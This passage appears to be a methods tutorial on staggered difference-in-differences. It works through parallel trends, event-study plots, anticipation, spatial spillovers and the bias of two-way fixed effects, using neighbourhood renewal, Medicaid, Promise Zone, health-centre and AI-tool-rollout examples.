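# Staggered difference-in-differences for neighbourhood shocks and for AI rollouts

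## What the design compares and what it assumes

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of an event or policy. The analyst measures how much an outcome changed in the places or organisations that the policy reached, and subtracts the change over the same period in those it did not reach. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The staggered form is for policies that arrive at different dates in different places.

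The design addresses the problem that nobody can observe what would have happened without the shock or rollout. If a city replaces a public housing estate with new homes and home sales in the surrounding area then rise, nobody knows how many homes would have sold if the old estate had stayed. A firm that gives its staff an AI tool and then records higher output has the same problem. In the housing example, the area's past sales are a poor substitute for the missing number because sales may have risen everywhere that year. Sales in other areas are also a poor substitute because cities rebuild estates in particular kinds of places.

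### Two groups and two periods

In an invented example, yearly home sales per 1,000 homes rise from 20 to 26 in the rebuilt (treated) areas and from 22 to 25 in comparison areas, which the city left alone. The estimated effect of rebuilding is the treated areas' gain minus the comparison areas' gain, or 6 − 3 = 3 sales a year per 1,000 homes.

This assumes that sales in the treated areas would have risen from 20 to 23 without the rebuilding. The estimate is right only if that is true. If a new rail station would have lifted sales there by 5 anyway, they would have reached 25, so the true effect is 1 and the estimate of 3 is too high by 2. If sales would have risen by only 1, the true effect is 5.

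Write $Y_t(1)$ for the outcome in period $t$ with treatment and $Y_t(0)$ for the outcome without it, with period 1 before the rebuilding and period 2 after. Let $D=1$ mark treated areas and $D=0$ comparison areas, and let $E$ stand for an average. The quantity of interest is the average effect of treatment on the treated, or ATT:

$$ATT = E[Y_2(1) - Y_2(0) \mid D=1]$$

The assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without treatment is called parallel trends:

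$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid D=1] = E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid D=0]$$

The left-hand side contains $Y_2(0)$ for treated areas, which is the missing number itself. No dataset, however large, contains it.

Parallel trends allows the groups to differ in level. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) give a simple model in which the assumption holds. Each unit's untreated outcome is the sum of a constant specific to that unit, a change common to all units in that period, and a shock unrelated to who gets treated. Under this model, a city can pick areas because their sales are always low, but not because their sales are about to recover. The assumption is therefore doubtful for units that choose their own treatment dates, since they may choose them based on how they expect their outcomes to change.

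Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale of measurement. If sales would have risen from 20 to 23 in the treated areas without treatment, and rose from 22 to 25 in the comparison areas, both groups gained 3, but the percentage increases differ, at 15 and 13.6 per cent. An analyst who assumed equal percentage growth would put the untreated figure at 22.7 and the effect at 3.3 instead of 3. This gap is small, but it grows with the difference in starting levels, and there is often no obvious reason to prefer one scale.

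Baker and colleagues do the same calculation with real data on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which states could choose to expand from 2014. They compare deaths per 100,000 adults in 978 counties whose states expanded in 2014 with deaths in 1,222 counties whose states had not expanded by 2019. Between 2013 and 2014 the rate rose from 419.2 to 428.5 in the expanding counties and from 474.0 to 483.1 in the others, which gives an effect of about 0.1 deaths per 100,000, allowing for rounding in these figures. When they weight each county by its population, the estimate becomes −2.6. The unweighted estimate is the effect in the average county and the weighted one is the effect on the average adult, so neither corrects the other. Evaluators face the same choice between the average area and the average resident for a housing programme, or between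 the average branch and the average worker for a software rollout.

### Different dates

Most programmes do not start everywhere at once. A unit is whatever receives treatment and is followed over time, such as an area, firm, branch or region. Under staggered adoption, units start treatment at different dates and then stay treated. Units that start in the same period form a cohort. Event time counts periods from a unit's own start. For a unit that starts in period $g$, event time in period $t$ is $e = t - g$, which is negative before the start. The comparison group can be the never-treated units, which in practice means those not treated by the end of the data, or all not-yet-treated units, which also include those that start later.

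In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the AI coding tool Cursor in open-source projects, the units are code repositories. A cohort is the set of repositories that adopted Cursor in the same period, and the comparison observations come from repositories not yet using it.

With several cohorts there is no longer a single effect to estimate. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, proposed starting from a separate effect for each cohort in each period:

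$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t(g) - Y_t(\infty) \mid G = g]$$

Here $G$ is the period in which a unit starts, $Y_t(g)$ is its outcome in period $t$ if it starts in period $g$, and $Y_t(\infty)$ is its outcome if it never starts. $ATT(g,t)$ is the average difference, among units that started in period $g$, between their outcome in period $t$ and the outcome they would have had if they had never started. Each effect comes from a two-group calculation like the one above. The "before" period is $g-1$, the last one before the cohort started, and the comparison units are still untreated in period $t$.

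Extend the invented example to two cohorts of rebuilt areas and one group that the city never rebuilds:

| Home sales per 1,000 homes | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilt in 2021 | 20 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| Rebuilt in 2023 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 28 |
| Never rebuilt | 22 | 25 | 26 | 28 |

The 2021 cohort gained 9 between 2020 and 2022. The never-treated areas and the 2023 cohort, which was not yet treated, each gained 4, so $ATT(2021, 2022) = 9 - 4 = 5$. By 2023 the 2023 cohort had been treated too, so only the never-treated areas could serve as a comparison. Between 2020 and 2023 the 2021 cohort gained 12 and the never-treated areas gained 6, so $ATT(2021, 2023) = 12 - 6 = 6$. For the 2023 cohort the "before" year is 2022. Between 2022 and 2023 this cohort gained 6 and the never-treated areas gained 2, so $ATT(2023, 2023) = 6 - 2 = 4$.

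The older method, two-way fixed effects, fits one regression with a constant for each unit and one for each period. With two groups and two periods, it gives exactly the subtraction above. When treatment dates are staggered, it can be badly biased because it also uses already-treated units as comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2026) still describe it as by far the leading approach in applied work in their software guide, *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*.

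### Reading an event-study plot

Published studies usually present their results as an event-study plot, with event time on the horizontal axis. The height of each point is the gap between treated and comparison units at that event time, minus the same gap in a base period. The base is usually event time −1, the last period before treatment, and the point there is zero by construction.

The gap between the cohort rebuilt in 2023 and the never-rebuilt areas was −4 in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and it closed to 0 in 2023. Measured against 2022, the plotted points are therefore 0, 0, 0 and 4. Points from the start of treatment onward estimate the effect and show how it builds up or fades. Earlier points come from periods when neither group had been treated, so under the assumptions they should be near zero. A slope in those earlier points is a pre-trend, meaning that the groups' trends already differed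 before treatment.

A plot for several cohorts averages $ATT(g,t)$ over cohorts at each event time. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) writes the effect on cohort $g$ after $e$ periods as $ATT(g, g+e)$. The cohorts in the average can change from one event time to the next. With equal weights, the example gives 3.5 at event time 0 (the average of 3 and 4), then 5 and 6, which come from the 2021 cohort alone. Between event times 0 and 1, the 2021 cohort's effect grows by 2, from 3 to 5, but the average grows by only 1.5 because it includes the 2023 cohort's effect of 4 only at event time 0. In the Medicaid data, the 2019 cohort contributes only to event time 0. An analyst can avoid the problem by keeping only cohorts observed at every event time on the plot, but this discards data.

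The vertical bars through the points are confidence intervals. The procedure behind a 95 per cent interval covers the true value at a single point in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Across ten points, the chance that at least one interval misses is higher than 5 per cent. In their teaching slides *Linear Panel Event Studies*, Sun and Shapiro recommend simultaneous intervals, also called uniform bands, which are wider and cover the whole path of true values with the stated probability. Width matters as much as whether a bar crosses zero. In Baker and colleagues' plot for the 2014 Medicaid cohort, the average effect after expansion is −0.70 deaths per 100,000, with an interval from −4.64 to 3.24. The points before expansion average about 2.3, which is larger in size than all but one of the points after it, yet none of the points before expansion is statistically different from zero. A reader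 could take the plot as evidence for or against parallel trends, and the data are too imprecise to settle which.

The base period is worth checking before interpreting the shape of an event-study plot. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated 100 units, half of them treated on the same date. The treatment had no effect, but the treated units drifted upwards by 0.5 a period throughout. The traditional regression plot was roughly a straight line through the treatment date, so an experienced reader would rightly distrust any claimed effect. The default plot from the R package for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method was flat and then bent upwards at treatment, which looks like an effect. The default plot from the Stata package for another popular method, by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, climbed and then dropped sharply at treatment.

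The cause is that the base period changes at treatment. Before treatment, the R package by default compares each period with the one just before it, so a steady drift of 0.5 per period appears as a flat row of points at 0.5. After treatment, it compares each period with the last untreated one, so the same drift accumulates to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on. The Stata package measures points before treatment from the earliest period and points after it from the average of all periods before treatment. By Roth's formulas, the same drift then puts the last point before treatment at 7.5 and the next one at 4.25. Setting a "universal" base period in the R package fixes this for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method by measuring every point from event time −1. Roth found no equally clean fix for the Borusyak method. A plot whose caption does not give the base period is hard to use as evidence on trends.

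### No anticipation and no spillovers

The design needs two other assumptions besides parallel trends. The first, no anticipation, is that outcomes do not respond before the recorded treatment date. Suppose the city announced the rebuilding a year ahead and buyers acted early, so that sales in the year before work began were 20 instead of 18. Without the programme, sales would then have reached 21 after the rebuilding instead of 26, so the true effect is 5. The estimate is still 3, because the base year already includes part of the effect. Baker and colleagues address this by counting treatment as beginning at the announcement if the announcement itself changed behaviour.

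The other assumption is that there are no spillovers, meaning that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcomes. Suppose the new homes drew buyers away from the comparison areas, which would otherwise have reached 26 sales instead of 25. The underlying rise was then 4, the treated areas would have reached 24 without the new homes, and the true effect is 2, so the estimate is too high. If the rebuilding instead made nearby comparison areas more attractive, the subtraction removes part of the effect and the estimate is too low. Firms that compete for the same customers raise the same concern.

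*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains how two of these errors combine under staggered adoption. With never-treated units as the comparison, the estimate equals the true effect, minus any anticipation already present in the base period, plus all departures from parallel trends accumulated since then. The two errors can therefore cancel, and an estimate may look reasonable only because they do. Because the departures accumulate, a claim about effects after five years requires parallel trends to hold through all five years, which is a stronger assumption than a claim about the first year requires.

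### What data from before treatment can show

Data from before any unit is treated can't reveal spillovers, because there is no treatment yet to spill over. Pre-treatment data can show that either no anticipation or parallel trends has failed, but not which. Sun and Shapiro's slides show that either failure could make the treated and comparison lines begin to diverge before the treatment date. Suppose the treated units gain 1 on the comparison units between event times −2 and −1, and the estimate at event time 0 is 3. The true effect is 2 if the gain was part of a drift that continued at the same rate, but 4 if it was anticipation. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the data, such as the date of the announcement.

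Parallel trends after treatment is, as Callaway and Sant'Anna put it, "fundamentally untestable". Baker and colleagues point out that pre-trends measure the right kind of difference but in the wrong periods. Similar trends before treatment make similar trends afterwards more believable, but how much more depends on whether the forces behind them stayed the same. Failing to detect a pre-trend is weaker evidence than observing similar trends, because many pre-trend tests have little power to find one.

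### Which version of parallel trends

When treatment dates are staggered, the parallel trends assumption has several versions, which cover different units and periods. The strongest covers all units, including the never treated, in all periods. It lets the analyst use every untreated observation and average over the whole history before treatment, which can make estimates more precise. The analyst can also test it directly with data from before treatment. A weaker version covers only the periods from just before the first cohort starts treatment onward. It doesn't restrict earlier trends, so flat pre-trends are reassuring but not assumed.

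Roth and colleagues give a three-period example in which relying on the stronger version can increase bias. Some units start treatment in period 3, and the others never start. One estimator measures the change from period 2, the other from the average of periods 1 and 2. If treated units gain 1 per period on the comparison units for reasons unrelated to treatment, the bias is 1 with the first baseline and 1.5 with the second, which allows more time for drift. If there is no drift, the longer baseline may well be more precise. The difference between estimates can be large in practice. From the same Medicaid data, Baker and colleagues get an average effect of −0.70 when they measure from 2013 alone and −2.53 from a regression that in effect measures from the average of 2009 to 2013.

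The parallel trends assumption can also be limited to units that are eventually treated. An analyst might believe that estates on a city's rebuilding list would have followed parallel trends without rebuilding, but doubt that they resemble districts the city never considered. Leaving out the never-treated areas avoids that comparison but shortens the study, because no untreated units remain once the last cohort starts. The analyst must also assume that the order of the list was unrelated to how each area was doing. Using never-treated units avoids the problem of treatment dates chosen in response to past outcomes, but these units may have stayed untreated for reasons related to their own trends, and there may be few of them.

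In their Medicaid analysis, Baker and colleagues compare each cohort with all units not yet treated, including those never treated, and assume parallel trends only after treatment. They preferred this to requiring parallel trends from 2009 to 2014 or relying only on states that had still not expanded Medicaid by 2024.

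## Defining the treated area, the treatment date and the exposed neighbours

The invented city came with a list of rebuilt areas and the year rebuilding began in each, but a real evaluator has to draw up that list. The evaluator must decide how far the treated area extends around a site, which of several dates to use as the start of treatment, how much an area has to change before it counts as treated, and which untreated areas are close enough to be affected. These decisions come before any regression, and they can triple an estimate or make it disappear.

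### The size of the area

Suppose that rebuilding an estate raises yearly sales by 3 per 1,000 homes in the blocks beside it and has no effect further away. If the unit is a census tract, which in the US has a few thousand residents, and those blocks hold a quarter of its homes, sales in the tract rise by only 0.75 per 1,000. That is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. Using single blocks as the unit would capture the full increase, but so few homes sell in one block in a year that the sales rate varies widely from year to year. Effects also spill over more easily between small units.

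An evaluator can avoid relying on administrative borders by counting everything within a set distance of the site as treated and using an outer ring for comparison. *Causal Inference for Spatial Treatments* (2020) uses the example of grocery stores and nearby restaurants to show how hard it is to place the outer ring. Restaurants far from a store may differ from those beside it, especially if the store's owners chose the site strategically. Restaurants in the outer ring also tended to be closer to other grocery stores, so the difference in exposure between the two rings was less than one full store.

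Some evaluators therefore use three zones. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of road collisions around London's low-traffic neighbourhoods, separates the area inside each scheme, a 500-metre buffer around it and the rest of the borough. If traffic has just moved, collisions should fall inside the scheme and rise in the buffer. The analyst chooses the buffer's width, so the study also tries 250 and 1,000 metres.

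### Which date counts

The treatment date of a rebuilding project could be its announcement, funding award, demolition or opening. Suppose the city announces a project in 2019, which immediately adds 2 sales per 1,000 homes, and the new homes open in 2022, which adds 3 more. An evaluator who dates treatment from the opening uses 2021 as the baseline, when sales were already 2 higher, and finds an effect of 3 instead of 5. An evaluator who dates it from the announcement uses 2018 as the baseline and finds an effect of 2 in each year from 2019 to 2021 and 5 in 2022.

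The second path is right, although its four-year average of 2.75 is neither the effect of the announcement nor that of the new homes. The earlier date also requires parallel trends to hold from 2018, but it is usually the safer choice if the evaluator reports the whole path. A date that is too early only adds some zeros or small effects to the average, whereas the evaluator can't use later data to correct the error from a date that is too late.

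### How much change counts: food and drink in London

Rebuilding an estate is a discrete event, but many neighbourhood changes happen gradually. In *Does Entry of Food-and-Drink Establishments Raise Local House Prices?*, Liu and Zhao (2026) had to decide when a gradual increase in cafés counts as an event. Their units are 4,831 small census areas in London with about 1,500 residents each, and the outcome is the logarithm of house prices in each year.

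They date openings by energy performance certificates, which commercial premises in England generally need when someone builds, sells or lets them. Certificates for restaurants, cafés, pubs and takeaways therefore cluster around new openings, but a refurbishment or a sale can also produce one. In the preferred design, treatment starts in the first year an area records at least two such certificates, provided it recorded none in the previous two years. This condition is meant to separate a wave of new businesses from the constant turnover of a busy high street.

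Liu and Zhao compare three versions of the design:

| Definition | Treated areas | Pre-trend test p-value, stacked | Pre-trend test p-value, Sun–Abraham | Effect after 4 years | Effect after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two certificates in a year | 1,084 | 0.342 | 0.223 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Same, with none in the previous two years (preferred) | 774 | 0.241 | 0.472 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
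| Preferred, without comparison areas that border treated ones | 774 | 0.126 | 0.239 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

In the preferred version, prices rise by about 0.5 per cent in the year of entry, 1.2 per cent a year later, 1.8 per cent after two years, 3.7 per cent after four and 3.4 per cent after five. Liu and Zhao plot the coefficients for two to five years before entry but don't tabulate them, and describe them as "small and imprecise". The joint test of these four coefficients has a p-value of 0.241, so if all four true values were zero, estimates at least this far from zero would turn up in about 24 per cent of samples.

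These figures come from a stacked estimator, which builds a separate comparison for each cohort and pools them. A second estimator, by Sun and Abraham, gives 0.5, 1.2, 1.6, 3.6 and 3.3 per cent at the same five points, never more than 0.2 percentage points from the first. This suggests that the method of averaging across cohorts doesn't explain the result. The agreement is weak evidence on anything else, because both estimators use the same areas, dates and comparison group. If restaurateurs open where prices are about to rise, both will be wrong by a similar amount. Liu and Zhao name this as the central threat to their design. When they run the same design on new housing construction instead of prices, the coefficients after four and five years are also positive, at 0.094 and 0.041 on a roughly logarithmic scale. Redevelopment may therefore have happened alongside the openings, but they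 give no standard errors for these coefficients.

The cohort counts imply that the 310 areas that meet the looser rule but not the preferred one stay in the comparison group, since the 4,057 comparison areas for the latest cohorts are all those that never qualify under the preferred rule. If openings do raise prices, including these areas raises the comparison trend and lowers the estimate. The certificate records also begin in 2008, so nobody can check the full two-year lookback for the 2008 and 2009 cohorts. The 2009 cohort is the largest, with 178 of the 774 treated areas, and some of those areas may have had many cafés opening in 2007.

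*Does Commercial Investment Drive Neighborhood Upgrading?* also uses London certificates and covers 21,189 restaurant and café openings. It gives each area its own linear trend and estimates a price rise of 4.1 per cent after four years, close to Liu and Zhao's figure. The data pass a pre-trend test (p = 0.384), but the test is less informative here because the area trends remove any steady pre-trend.

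### Promise Zones: a blurred date and rejected applicants

Sometimes the treatment date is clear but the data record it imprecisely. The US government announced Promise Zones in 2013 and designated them in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A zone's local organisations received five full-time volunteers, a federal liaison officer and preference for certain grants. Bryant (2025), in *Place-Based Policies for Neighborhood Improvement*, studied the 14 urban zones, which won in a competition with about 120 applications. Because the chance of winning was low, residents and businesses seem unlikely to have responded before designation.

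The outcomes are the problem. The main US household survey publishes tract figures only as five-year averages, which Bryant labels by their last year. The figure for 2014 averages 2010 to 2014, so it contains one treated year for a zone designated in 2014. If $\tau_e$ is the true effect at event time $e$, the plotted effect is

$$A_e = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(\tau_e + \tau_{e-1} + \tau_{e-2} + \tau_{e-3} + \tau_{e-4}\right)$$

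In five-year averages, an effect that jumped to 10 at once and stayed there would appear as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which a reader could mistake for slow growth. Bryant therefore greys out event times 0 to 3 and averages the effect over event times 4 to 7, when all five years in each average fall after designation.

An appendix gives a way to estimate the effects for single years. Subtracting neighbouring points gives $A_1 - A_0 = (\tau_1 - \tau_{-4})/5$. If parallel trends held exactly before treatment, $\tau_{-4}$ is zero and $\tau_1 = 5(A_1 - A_0)$. But the factor of 5 also multiplies the noise and any small departure from parallel trends.

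Bryant's comparison units are tracts in zones that reached the final round of the competition and lost. A freedom of information request supplied their locations. Before the programme they resembled the winners much more than the winners' own neighbours did:

| 2006–2010 average | Winning tracts | Finalist tracts | Tracts within a mile of a winning zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poverty rate | 34% | 37% | 24% |
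| Median household income | $28,800 | $27,000 | $41,000 |
| Share of residents employed | 40% | 35% | 46% |

Relative to the finalists, poverty in the winning zones fell by 2.0 percentage points (standard error 0.9), median household income rose by 8.1 per cent (3.1) and the employed share rose by 1.6 points (0.7). An index combining the three rose by 0.20 standard deviations (0.07). For the index, the Sun–Abraham estimator gives 0.21 and the single-year calculation gives 0.22.

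Finalists are better comparisons than tracts that never applied, because they applied for the same programme and passed the same quality threshold. But the judges scored applicants on their plans and their capacity to carry them out, and mostly chose the highest scorers, so the winners may have been about to improve anyway. When Bryant allows for a linear pre-trend as steep as the imprecise early estimates permit, the intervals for all four outcomes include zero.

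### How spillovers bias the estimate

The tracts within a mile of a zone would have been a poor comparison group even if they had looked like the winners, because the programme may have changed them too. Let $c$ be the change that every area would have seen without the programme, $\tau$ the effect on treated areas and $s$ the average effect on comparison areas. The treated areas change by $c + \tau$ and the comparison areas by $c + s$, so the estimate is

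$$(c + \tau) - (c + s) = \tau - s$$

If the comparison areas next to the site gain $s$, the estimate is too small by $s$, and if they lose $s$, it is too large by $s$. If only a share $p$ of the comparison areas is affected, the error is $p$ times the effect on the affected areas.

In the first invented example, sales rose by 6 in the treated areas and by an average of 3 in the comparison areas, so the estimate was 3. Suppose that half of the comparison areas border a rebuilt estate and gained 4, while the more distant half gained 2. If the distant areas show how much sales would have risen everywhere without the rebuilding, the effect of rebuilding is 6 − 2 = 4 and the spillover on the bordering areas is 4 − 2 = 2. The first estimate was too small by 1, because a spillover of 2 in half of the comparison areas raised their average by 1.

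Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proves this result and shows that $\tau$ is the total effect, which adds the effect of an area's own treatment to whatever it gains or loses from other treated areas nearby. A national government evaluating a whole programme needs the total effect, but a town deciding whether to join needs the effect of its own participation given what its neighbours are doing, which Butts calls the switching effect.

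Butts uses the formula to explain a long-standing conflict between studies of Empowerment Zones, an earlier US programme of tax incentives and grants for poor districts. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with rejected applicants, mostly far away, and found significant falls in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared the zones with tracts within 1,000 feet and found almost no effect. Both results make sense if poverty also fell just outside the zones.

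Bryant's data on a similar programme offer some support for this explanation. Bryant compared tracts just outside winning zones with tracts just outside finalist zones and found that, half a mile from the border, the effect was about half as large as inside. An evaluation that used those tracts as the comparison group would have found only about half of the true effect. However, Bryant also cites Hanson and Rohlin, who found that businesses moved into Empowerment Zones from nearby areas. Such losses would make a comparison with the neighbours overstate the gain. The explanation therefore depends on which spillover was larger, and nobody has measured that directly for poverty.

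### Keeping exposed neighbours apart

The simplest remedy is to drop the nearby comparison areas, as one evaluation of the US public housing programme HOPE VI did within a mile of each site. Butts's remedy keeps them in the data and estimates the effect on them separately. The analyst picks a distance beyond which it is reasonable to assume no spillover, then divides the area within it into rings. For a single treatment date the regression is

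$$y_{it} = \tau D_{it} + \sum_r \delta_r (1 - D_{it})\,Ring_{ir} + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $D_{it}$ equals 1 for a treated area after treatment, and $Ring_{ir}$ equals 1 after treatment if area $i$ lies in ring $r$ around the nearest treated area. The terms $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_t$ are area and period fixed effects. $\delta_r$ is the average spillover in ring $r$, and $\tau$ is the total effect, measured against areas outside every ring. One wide ring would remove the same bias from $\tau$, but several narrow ones show how the spillover changes with distance.

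With staggered dates, an area can be a clean comparison in 2021 and stop being one in 2023, when the city rebuilds the estate next door. Butts handles this with a two-stage method, one of a family of imputation estimators:

1. For each area and year, mark whether the area is treated and whether a treated area lies within the chosen distance.
2. Using only observations that are neither treated nor exposed, fit a constant for each area and one for each year.
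3. Subtract these constants from every observation, including the treated and exposed ones. The remainder estimates the effect on that area in that year.
4. Regress the remainders on indicators for treatment and for each ring, separately by event time if the analyst wants a path.

The standard errors have to account for the estimation error in the constants from the second step. The method also needs at least one clean observation for every area, so it can't use an area that was already close to a treated one when the data began.

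The correction matters in Butts's reanalysis of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the 1930s programme that brought dams and cheap electricity to a poor region of the US. The ordinary estimate is that, between 1940 and 2000, the programme cut agricultural employment by 5.1 per cent a decade and raised manufacturing employment by 5.6 per cent. With four 50-mile rings, the agricultural effect becomes −7.4 per cent, because nearby counties lost farm workers too. The manufacturing effect shrinks to 3.5 per cent, with a standard error of 2.2, because nearby counties lost manufacturing jobs. The manufacturing losses are 2.0 per cent in the nearest ring and 3.0 per cent in the furthest, 150 to 200 miles away, so they don't fade with distance. Either the spillover reaches beyond 200 miles or the rings are picking up regional trends unrelated to the programme.

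If the distance used to define exposed neighbours is too short, the estimate stays biased, and if it is too long, few areas remain for comparison. In one of Butts's simulations, the true effect is 2 and spillovers reach 80 miles. Ignoring the spillovers gives a bias of 0.263. Adding an indicator for areas within 40 miles only reduces the bias to 0.219, while an 80-mile indicator removes it completely. When the spillovers stop at 40 miles, the 80-mile indicator does almost no harm. But the simulation gives distant counties the same underlying trend by construction, and in real data this assumption is harder to believe the further away the comparison areas are.

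### Distance on a map and distance in daily life

Butts's method works with any measure of closeness, including trade links between industries and social ties. Branches whose staff share advice about an AI tool could also count as close. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise allows rings based on travel time or commuting links, and recommends defining them before treatment starts. If they are defined later, the programme could affect which areas count as exposed.

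Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, measured closeness with mobile phone data. Boston made its Route 28 bus free in August 2021. When they compared tracts within 1 km of the route with tracts 2 to 8 km away, they found no significant change in visits to shops, restaurants and other destinations. They then grouped tracts into communities within which people mostly move, and compared the treated communities with others that had similar residents but exchanged few visitors with them. With this comparison, they found that visits rose by 15.7 per cent. Both estimates use synthetic control, which builds the comparison group from a weighted mix of untreated areas that tracked the treated ones beforehand.

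New York introduced its congestion charge in January 2025. The map-based comparison, which uses areas 5 to 15 km away, shows visits to the centre of Manhattan falling by 6.5 per cent. But the median commute into the charging zone is 13.1 km, and some trips had probably moved to the comparison areas. A positive $s$ alongside a negative $\tau$ makes the loss look larger than it was. When the comparison areas are chosen by mobility links, total visits show no significant change.

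The New York result follows closely from the formula, but the Boston result needs more caution. The treated communities cover most of Boston, so a single free bus route would have to account for a rise of nearly 16 per cent in those communities at a time when schools were reopening and pandemic restrictions had just ended. Communities with few links to central Boston may have recovered at a different pace.

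### Spillovers when neighbours adopt at different dates

Staggered dates complicate the bias formula because a unit's base year may already contain a spillover. For example, a county that opens a health centre in 1970 may border a county that has had one since 1967. Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, shows that the ordinary estimate for a cohort equals its total effect, minus the spillover it was already receiving in its base year, minus the growth since then in the spillover on comparison units, plus any difference in underlying trends. Tagawa avoids the base-year problem by measuring every cohort from one early year in which no unit was treated or exposed.

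The method then estimates the total effect by comparing a cohort with never-treated units that are also unexposed, and the switching effect by comparing it with never-treated units that have the same exposure. The total effect minus the switching effect is the spillover on the treated units, which is what they would have gained from their neighbours if they had not adopted themselves.

Tagawa applies this to the federal community health centres that opened in poor areas of the US in the 1960s and 1970s, with 114 treated counties and 2,423 never-treated ones. A county counts as exposed if another county within 75 miles has a centre. Tagawa measures the total effect and its two parts from 1959, but the ordinary estimate from the year before each county's centre opened. The estimates are changes in yearly deaths per 100,000 people aged 50 and over:

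| Years since the centre opened | Total effect | Effect of own centre | Effect of neighbours' centres | Ordinary estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −67.1 | −17.8 | −49.4 | −24.1 |
| 2 | −140.0 | −50.2 | −89.9 | −62.7 |
| 4 | −232.8 | −73.7 | −159.1 | −74.9 |

By the fourth year the total effect is three times the ordinary estimate. The 95 per cent interval for the total effect excludes zero from the first year after opening, while the interval for the effect of a county's own centre excludes it only from the third. Deaths also appear to fall in never-treated counties, by 13.9 per 100,000 at first and 45.7 after four years. This explains at most 46 of the gap of 158 deaths per 100,000 between the total effect and the ordinary estimate in the fourth year. The rest must come from spillovers already present in the base year, from differences in trends, or from the adjustment for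 county characteristics, which the ordinary estimate lacks.

Butts had studied the same centres with a 25-mile radius and found no spillover significantly different from zero, which fits the idea that poor patients don't travel far for routine care. Tagawa's result is harder to reconcile with that idea, since the centres of neighbours up to 75 miles away appear to save twice as many lives as a county's own. Mortality may instead have fallen faster, for reasons unrelated to the centres, in the regions where centres clustered than in the remote counties that stayed more than 75 miles from all of them. Tagawa finds no significant pre-trend (p = 0.308 for the total effect and 0.303 for the switching effect), but the test for the total effect covers only 1960 to 1964. For a centre that opened in 1974, the estimate after four years relies on parallel trends from 1959 to 1978.

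The estimates also depend on the choice of radius. Tagawa repeated the analysis with radii of 25, 50 and 100 miles, and with exposure measured by the number of nearby centres, by years of exposure and by distance bands. All the estimates stay negative, but the total and spillover effects are larger at 75 and 100 miles than at 50. Changing the radius also changes the effect being estimated, because it changes which counties count as unexposed.

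## Comparing areas treated at different dates without bias

A spillover spoils a comparison area because a neighbour's treatment changes its outcome. An area that the city has already rebuilt is also a poor comparison, even if it has no treated neighbours, because its outcome may still be responding to its own rebuilding. The two-way fixed effects regression uses such areas as comparisons when treatment dates are staggered:

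$$y_{it} = \beta D_{it} + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

As before, $D_{it}$ marks treated areas, and $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_t$ are the area and period constants. Using a single coefficient $\beta$ means assuming that treatment has the same effect in every area and period. If the effect varies, $\beta$ can be far from the average effect, even if parallel trends and no anticipation hold exactly.

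### A coefficient of zero when every effect is positive

In an example with two areas and three periods, every outcome would be 0 without treatment. The early area starts treatment in period 2, which raises its outcome by 1 in that period and by 3 in period 3. The late area starts treatment in period 3, and its outcome rises by 1 in that period.

| Outcome | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
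| Early area | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late area | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three effects are 1, 3 and 1, with an average of 1.67. The regression coefficient is exactly 0.

With these data, the coefficient is the average of two subtractions. Between periods 1 and 2, the early area starts treatment and gains 1, while the late area is still untreated and gains 0. The result is +1, which is the early area's true effect in period 2. Between periods 2 and 3, the late area starts treatment and gains 1. The early area serves as the comparison although it is already treated, and it gains 2, so the result is −1.

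Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2023), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call the comparison with the already treated area "forbidden". The early area's gain of 2 is entirely growth in its own treatment effect, but the subtraction removes it as if the late area would have gained 2 anyway. Write $\tau_{E2}$ and $\tau_{E3}$ for the early area's effects and $\tau_{L3}$ for the late area's effect. The coefficient is then

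$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tau_{E2}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tau_{L3} - (\tau_{E3} - \tau_{E2})\right] = \tau_{E2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{E3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{L3}$$

The weights on the three effects are 1, −1/2 and 1/2. They sum to one, but the early area's period-3 effect has a negative weight. With the numbers above, the coefficient is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. If the early area's period-3 effect is 4 instead of 3, the coefficient falls to −0.5, so a more successful programme appears harmful. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) gives the general result that the coefficient can be negative even when every effect is positive. The example contains no random noise, so a larger sample would not remove the bias.

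### Where the negative weight comes from

The regression fits the data using only area constants, period constants and one common effect. If the effects vary, the constants absorb part of them, as *Two-stage differences in differences* (Gardner, 2021) explains. In the example, the best fit puts the early area permanently 1 above the late area and has both areas rising by 0.5 in period 2 and by another 1.5 in period 3. Neither the gap nor the rise would exist without treatment, but because the constants account for both, the estimate of $\beta$ is 0.

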